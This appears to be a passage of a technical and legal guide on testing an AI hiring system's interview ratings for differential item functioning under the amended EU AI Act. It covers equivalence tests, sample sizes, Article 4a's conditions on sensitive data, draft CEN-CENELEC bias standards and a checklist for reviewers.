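Suppose one small office of the hiring company has interviewed 100 native and 40 non-native speakers. An analyst tests the rating "keeps accurate notes" and reports "no significant DIF", which the company wants to put in its compliance file. Article 11 of the AI Act, as the European Union amended it in July 2026, requires technical documentation to "demonstrate" that a high-risk system complies. The analyst's result may not do this, because the sample may have been too small to detect DIF.

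### Why "no significant DIF" proves little

In the batch of 1,000 native and 400 non-native speakers, the DIF for "communicates clearly" was 0.79 logits, with a standard error of about 0.13. With a tenth as many people, the standard error is about 3.2 times as large, or 0.42. A significance test at the 5% level then flags only estimates beyond 1.96 × 0.42 = 0.82 logits.

If the small office's raters were as unfair about notes as the other raters were about clarity, the analyst would still report "no significant DIF" about 53% of the time. Relying on the significance test therefore gives providers a reason to collect little data. A provider can easily pass with a serious bias if it has 140 interviews, but may be flagged for a trivial difference if it has 12,000.

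### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise.

1. Set the tolerance before seeing the results. Here it is 0.43 logits, which is one unit on the ETS scale and an odds ratio of 1.53.
2. Estimate the DIF and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
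4. Conclude that the DIF is within the tolerance only if the whole interval lies between −0.43 and 0.43.

The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the tolerance. The 95% intervals in the company's original claim are stricter because they allow only a 2.5% risk at each end.

With 1,000 and 400 people, the interval extends 0.22 logits on either side of the estimate, so the rating passes if the estimate is within 0.21 of zero. With 100 and 40 people, it extends 0.69 logits on either side. That is wider than the tolerance, so the rating cannot pass even if the estimate is exactly zero.

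| Native and non-native speakers | Estimated DIF | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 40 | 0.50 | −0.19 to 1.19 | No | Undecided |
| 1,000 and 400 | 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.32 | No | Within tolerance |
| 1,000 and 400 | 0.79 | 0.57 to 1.01 | Yes | Outside tolerance |
| 9,000 and 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.20 | Yes | Within tolerance |

The first and last rows show that statistical significance can mislead. The small office has the larger DIF estimate, but it is not significant. The estimate for the full data set is significant, even though it is too small to matter by this standard.

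A provider should calculate the sample it needs before collecting data. With 1,000 native and 400 non-native speakers, a rating with no DIF has an 89% chance of passing, but a rating with DIF of 0.2 logits, which is within the tolerance, has only a 54% chance. For a rating with no DIF to have an 80% chance, the provider needs about 815 native and 326 non-native speakers. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the sample needed.

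One ETS unit (0.43 logits) is also a fairly generous tolerance. When about half the candidates get a "yes", it is a gap of nearly 11 percentage points, about twice what the company promised in its file. The gap falls to less than 5 points when 90% get a "yes".

The Omnibus allows small firms to submit simplified technical documentation, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence from 140 interviews. Pooling data is a better solution. The Mantel-Haenszel method needs only counts of "yes" and "no" by group and score, so ten small offices, or ten firms that use the same criteria, could combine their tables without sharing individual records. The combined table should keep each office's counts in separate rows, in case some offices are stricter than others.

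Like any DIF analysis, an equivalence test still cannot detect a bias that all the criteria share.

### Many criteria and small groups

If the company claims that *all twelve* criteria are within the tolerance, it doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. Any criterion that is really outside the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a false claim also has at most a 5% chance of passing. But with small samples, twelve fair criteria are unlikely to all pass. With groups of 1,000 and 400 people, the chance is about 24% if the results are independent. With groups of 9,000 and 3,000, it is close to 100%.

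The company does need to correct for multiple testing if it tests twelve criteria and claims equivalence only for those that pass. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by twelve.

In a search for DIF, by contrast, correcting for multiple comparisons makes bias harder to find. Suppose the company compares five pairs of groups on all twelve criteria and divides the 5% significance level by 60. With groups of 1,000 and 400 people, it will then flag only estimates above 0.44 logits, instead of 0.26. A provider could protect itself from findings of bias by adding pointless comparisons. It should therefore name a few main comparisons in advance, correct for those alone, and report the rest as exploratory.

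Groups that combine several characteristics soon become too small for precise DIF estimates. The 3,000 non-native speakers might include only 40 women over 60. One option is a multilevel model, which pulls each small group's estimate towards the average for all groups. Suppose these women have an estimated DIF of 0.9 logits with a standard error of 0.42, the average across groups is 0.1, and DIF typically varies between groups by 0.2. The model would lower the estimate to about 0.25. That is a reasonable guess if the women resemble the other groups, but it could hide a bias that affects only them.

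For a group of 40, a manual review may be better than a further search for a statistical solution. New raters could assess all 40 interviews from transcripts, mixed with those of other candidates, and the company could examine every disagreement. If that is impossible, the file should state that the result for this group is undecided.

### Testing again after release

The evidence describes particular raters, candidates and software, any of which can change. The company should repeat the analysis on fixed dates and whenever it changes the criteria, the raters or the model. It should also keep every result, because otherwise it could retest a failing criterion until it passes by chance.

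Released systems also affect their own future data, a problem specifically mentioned in Article 10(2)(f). If the company interviews only the people its system recommends, it will never see the suitable non-native speakers whom the system rejected, so the new records may look fair. It can avoid this by interviewing a random sample of rejected candidates each year.

### Article 4a and the use of sensitive data

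The company can run these tests only if it knows who belongs to which group. That creates a legal problem, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in principle prohibits the use of certain sensitive data. Van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that these "special categories" include four of the six characteristics that EU discrimination directives protect: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, are not special categories. First language isn't one either, but it can reveal ethnic origin, so the hiring company would be wise to apply the same safeguards to first-language data.

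People can give explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that valid consent is often impossible to obtain. A job applicant, for example, may fear that refusing will harm their chances.

Article 4a of the AI Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had proposed the lower standard of "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council both raised it. Providers must meet six conditions and comply with ordinary data protection law.

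| Condition | What it means for a DIF analysis |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The company explains why, for instance, simulated candidates are no substitute |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, with strong security and pseudonymisation | Analysts store group membership under a code, apart from names |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Only named analysts can open the data, and a log records when they do |
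| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Outside reviewers get tables of counts instead of records |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The company saves the counts and collects new data for later tests |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | The company records its reasons before it collects anything |

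The consequences in the right-hand column are based on a cautious reading of the article, because no court has interpreted it yet. Condition (d) could make independent checking difficult. Tables of counts mostly solve this problem, but a cell with only one or two people may identify them, so the company should merge such cells.

Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article "does not create any obligation" for these organisations to look for bias. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the permission should apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare.

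### When nobody recorded the group

Permission to use data on group membership helps little if the data don't exist. Van Bekkum lists three ways to obtain them: asking people, running a data donation campaign, or inferring group membership from other information. In the Golden Rule case, the plaintiffs inferred race from photographs.

Inference usually makes a bias look smaller. Suppose the company guesses candidates' first language from their names. Of the people it classifies as native speakers, 90% really are, and of those it classifies as non-native, 70% really are. If its mistakes are unrelated to the ratings,

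observed gap = true gap × (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.6 × true gap

A true gap of 7 points would appear as 4.2 points, just inside the company's tolerance of 5. To correct for this, the company can divide the estimate and its standard error by 0.6, but only after checking the accuracy of its guesses on people whose first language it knows. Even then, the correction fails if raters are harshest on the people whose names the method recognises as foreign. Inferring ethnicity probably also counts as processing sensitive data, so the company would still need a legal basis.

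Public statistics are a poor substitute for data on the people a system assesses. Van Bekkum gives a fictional example, based on a real audit in the Netherlands, in which a government body wants to know whether its system for detecting student-grant fraud disadvantages certain ethnic groups. Public figures on ethnicity by postcode would not help, because they describe the general population and probably do not represent students with grants.

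Some tests, such as the paired test of English and Polish names and the experiment with actors' recordings, need no sensitive data about real candidates. The company could also pay volunteers to take part in mock interviews. Volunteers can refuse more freely than candidates because no job is at stake, so their consent is more likely to be valid. Since condition (a) requires a provider to show that other data would not be effective, the company should try these tests first and explain what they cannot establish. A paired test of names, for instance, cannot show whether the old ratings were fair.

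### What to do with a flagged item

Once it has looked for the cause, a provider has four main options, and each has a cost.

| Response | When it makes sense | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | The ratings are wrong and the original material still exists | Time; new raters may share the old bias |
| Remove | Nobody can rate the item fairly, or it is irrelevant | The label covers less of the construct, and biases that had cancelled out may reappear |
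| Model separately | The other items are sound anchors | The correction depends on those anchors and treats candidates differently by group, which needs legal advice |
| Keep, with reasons | The difference belongs to the construct | The gap remains, and the provider may have to justify it under discrimination law |

Rerating "communicates clearly" in all 12,000 interviews would take 2,000 hours at ten minutes each. Rerating only the non-native speakers would save three-quarters of that time but create a new problem, because the two groups would then have different raters. The company could instead rerate a random sample from both groups and train the system to score clarity on that sample alone.

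Relabelling is usually the best choice when it is possible, because it corrects the mistake itself. Removing an item could have made the total score on the Mini-Mental State Examination more biased, even though removal takes little work and looks decisive. Whichever option the provider chooses, it should test the complete label again afterwards.

People who know the subject may also see options that a statistician would miss. Benjamin Xie and colleagues studied this in *Domain Experts' Interpretations of Assessment Bias in a Scaled, Online Computer Science Curriculum* (2021), using answers from nearly 20,000 students on the teaching platform Code.org. Six of the 17 questions put girls at a disadvantage. Thirteen put a combined group of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students at a disadvantage compared with white and Asian students.

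The researchers then discussed the results with seven curriculum designers, who considered each question's wording alongside students' identities, what the course had already taught and the purpose of the assessment. A flagged question could therefore be a reason to change a lesson rather than delete the question. This suits a course better than a hiring system, since a hiring company cannot go back and teach its past applicants. Seven designers is also a small sample, and the study shows how experts reason about DIF, not whether their changes reduce it. With 13 of 17 questions flagged in one direction, few unflagged questions remained to serve as a standard for comparison.

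### Who may set the tolerance

The AI Act sets no numerical threshold, so in practice the provider has to propose one, and it has an interest in a lenient one. Citing the ETS categories is not enough to justify the threshold, because ETS designed them for choosing test questions.

The company can give a better justification by counting the people affected. Among its 3,000 non-native speakers, a gap of 5 percentage points means 150 missing "yes" ratings, and a gap of 0.43 logits means about 320 if roughly half the candidates get a "yes". The company should also estimate how many people would lose a recommendation because of the missing ratings. Support staff, a trade union or an organisation representing migrants can then argue about whether that number is acceptable.

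Courts have avoided fixed thresholds too. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in Britain had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not, on the face of it, show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later found the gap large enough to require justification and accepted the one the government gave. This was a raw gap, so the case gives even less guidance on how large a matched gap can be tolerated.

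Choosing a numerical threshold does not give a provider legal certainty. But if the provider sets the threshold in advance, consults the people affected and records its reasons, a regulator can challenge a specific choice or reason.

### What the draft standards cover

CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards organisations, are drafting standards that could settle some of these questions. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation provides the secretariat, describes the two most relevant drafts:

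- **prEN 18283** covers the assessment and treatment of bias, whether it comes from the data or from design choices such as the algorithm.
- **prEN 18284** covers the creation and management of data sets, with metrics for qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

The drafters planned to send both standards to the Commission by 15 June, before a public consultation known as the enquiry, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development in July. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), an entry from the German standards organisation, lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026 but does not show whether the enquiry has opened.

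The public summaries of the two drafts do not mention DIF or measurement invariance, though the full drafts are confidential and may do so. The data guide from the Spanish agency AESIA does not appear to mention them either. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* includes a June 2025 outline of the data set standard. An invariance test would fit in the outline's section on annotations, which includes removing bias from them.

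The bias standard may also have a loophole. According to DIN's summary, it concerns bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". Harsh ratings for accents would be unwanted bias if the hiring company specified that its label measures skill, but they might not count if it specified that the label measures raters' opinions. The standard therefore needs a rule about which constructs a provider may choose, or at least a requirement to justify the choice.

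According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the cited standard then gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they have met the requirements it covers. If the standards omit measurement invariance, a provider could gain that presumption without checking whether its labels mean the same in each group.

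### Should standards bodies make these choices?

The case for leaving them to standards bodies is mainly practical. A common method would let regulators compare files, and small firms would not have to invent their own statistics. Legislators could hardly write rules for matching variables into an Act. Consultation can also stop a weak draft. A draft of a separate standard, for quality management, drew 1,288 comments at the enquiry stage and failed to win enough votes. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the drafters reviewed the comments and sent a new version to a formal vote, and the standard had been published by July. Trade unions also proposed additions to the bias standard.

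Critics object that a tolerance for bias is a decision about people's rights, which technical committees have no mandate to make. *Standardised bias?* questions the feasibility and legitimacy of the process and its effect on fundamental rights. The committee is also hard to observe. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that only participants receive the minutes and the list of participants, and cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing the minutes. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published by the European Ombudsman on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency.

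The objection is stronger because CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure for delayed AI standards, including those on data sets and bias. The law firm CMS reports that supporters think this balances urgency with transparency, while critics think the smaller drafting group weakens consensus. If an enquiry is positive, the bodies can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They call the measure exceptional and temporary, but a provider could meanwhile rely on a standard with known, uncorrected faults.

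The Commission could write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or deficient. A public institution would then be responsible for the result, though it would still need the same experts. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for using common specifications (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

It is probably best for standards bodies to specify the method and for a more public process to set the tolerance, because how many people may lose a fair chance at a job is largely a question of political values. A standard could require equivalence tests, a minimum chance of detecting bias and a table of counts, which depend much less on those values. Even the method has limits, as Davenport, who leads the working group, acknowledges by asking how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly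 necessary".

### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer can work through these questions without rerunning the whole analysis.

| Question | Send the file back if |
|---|---|
| What is the label meant to measure? | The answer just restates the label, such as "the rater's opinion" |
| When did the provider choose the groups, matching variable and tolerance? | The record has no date, or the date is later than the results |
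| Whom would a gap as large as the tolerance affect? | The file gives a statistic but no number of people |
| What evidence comes from outside the disputed ratings? | The same raters supplied both the label and the matching score, and nobody made an independent check |
| Does the whole confidence interval lie within the tolerance? | The file offers only "no significant DIF" |
| Could a sample of this size have passed? | The provider treats an undecided result as a pass |
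| How many tests did the provider run? | Only the successful ones appear |
| How did the provider learn who belongs to each group? | It guessed without measuring its errors, or used sensitive data without the written reasons that Article 4a requires |
| What is the raw gap? | The file reports only the matched gap |
| What did the provider do about each flagged item? | It deleted items and did not retest the complete label |
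| Can someone else repeat the main calculation? | The file has no table of counts by group and score |
| When is the next test? | The file names no date, no changes that would trigger a test and no plan for sampling rejected candidates |
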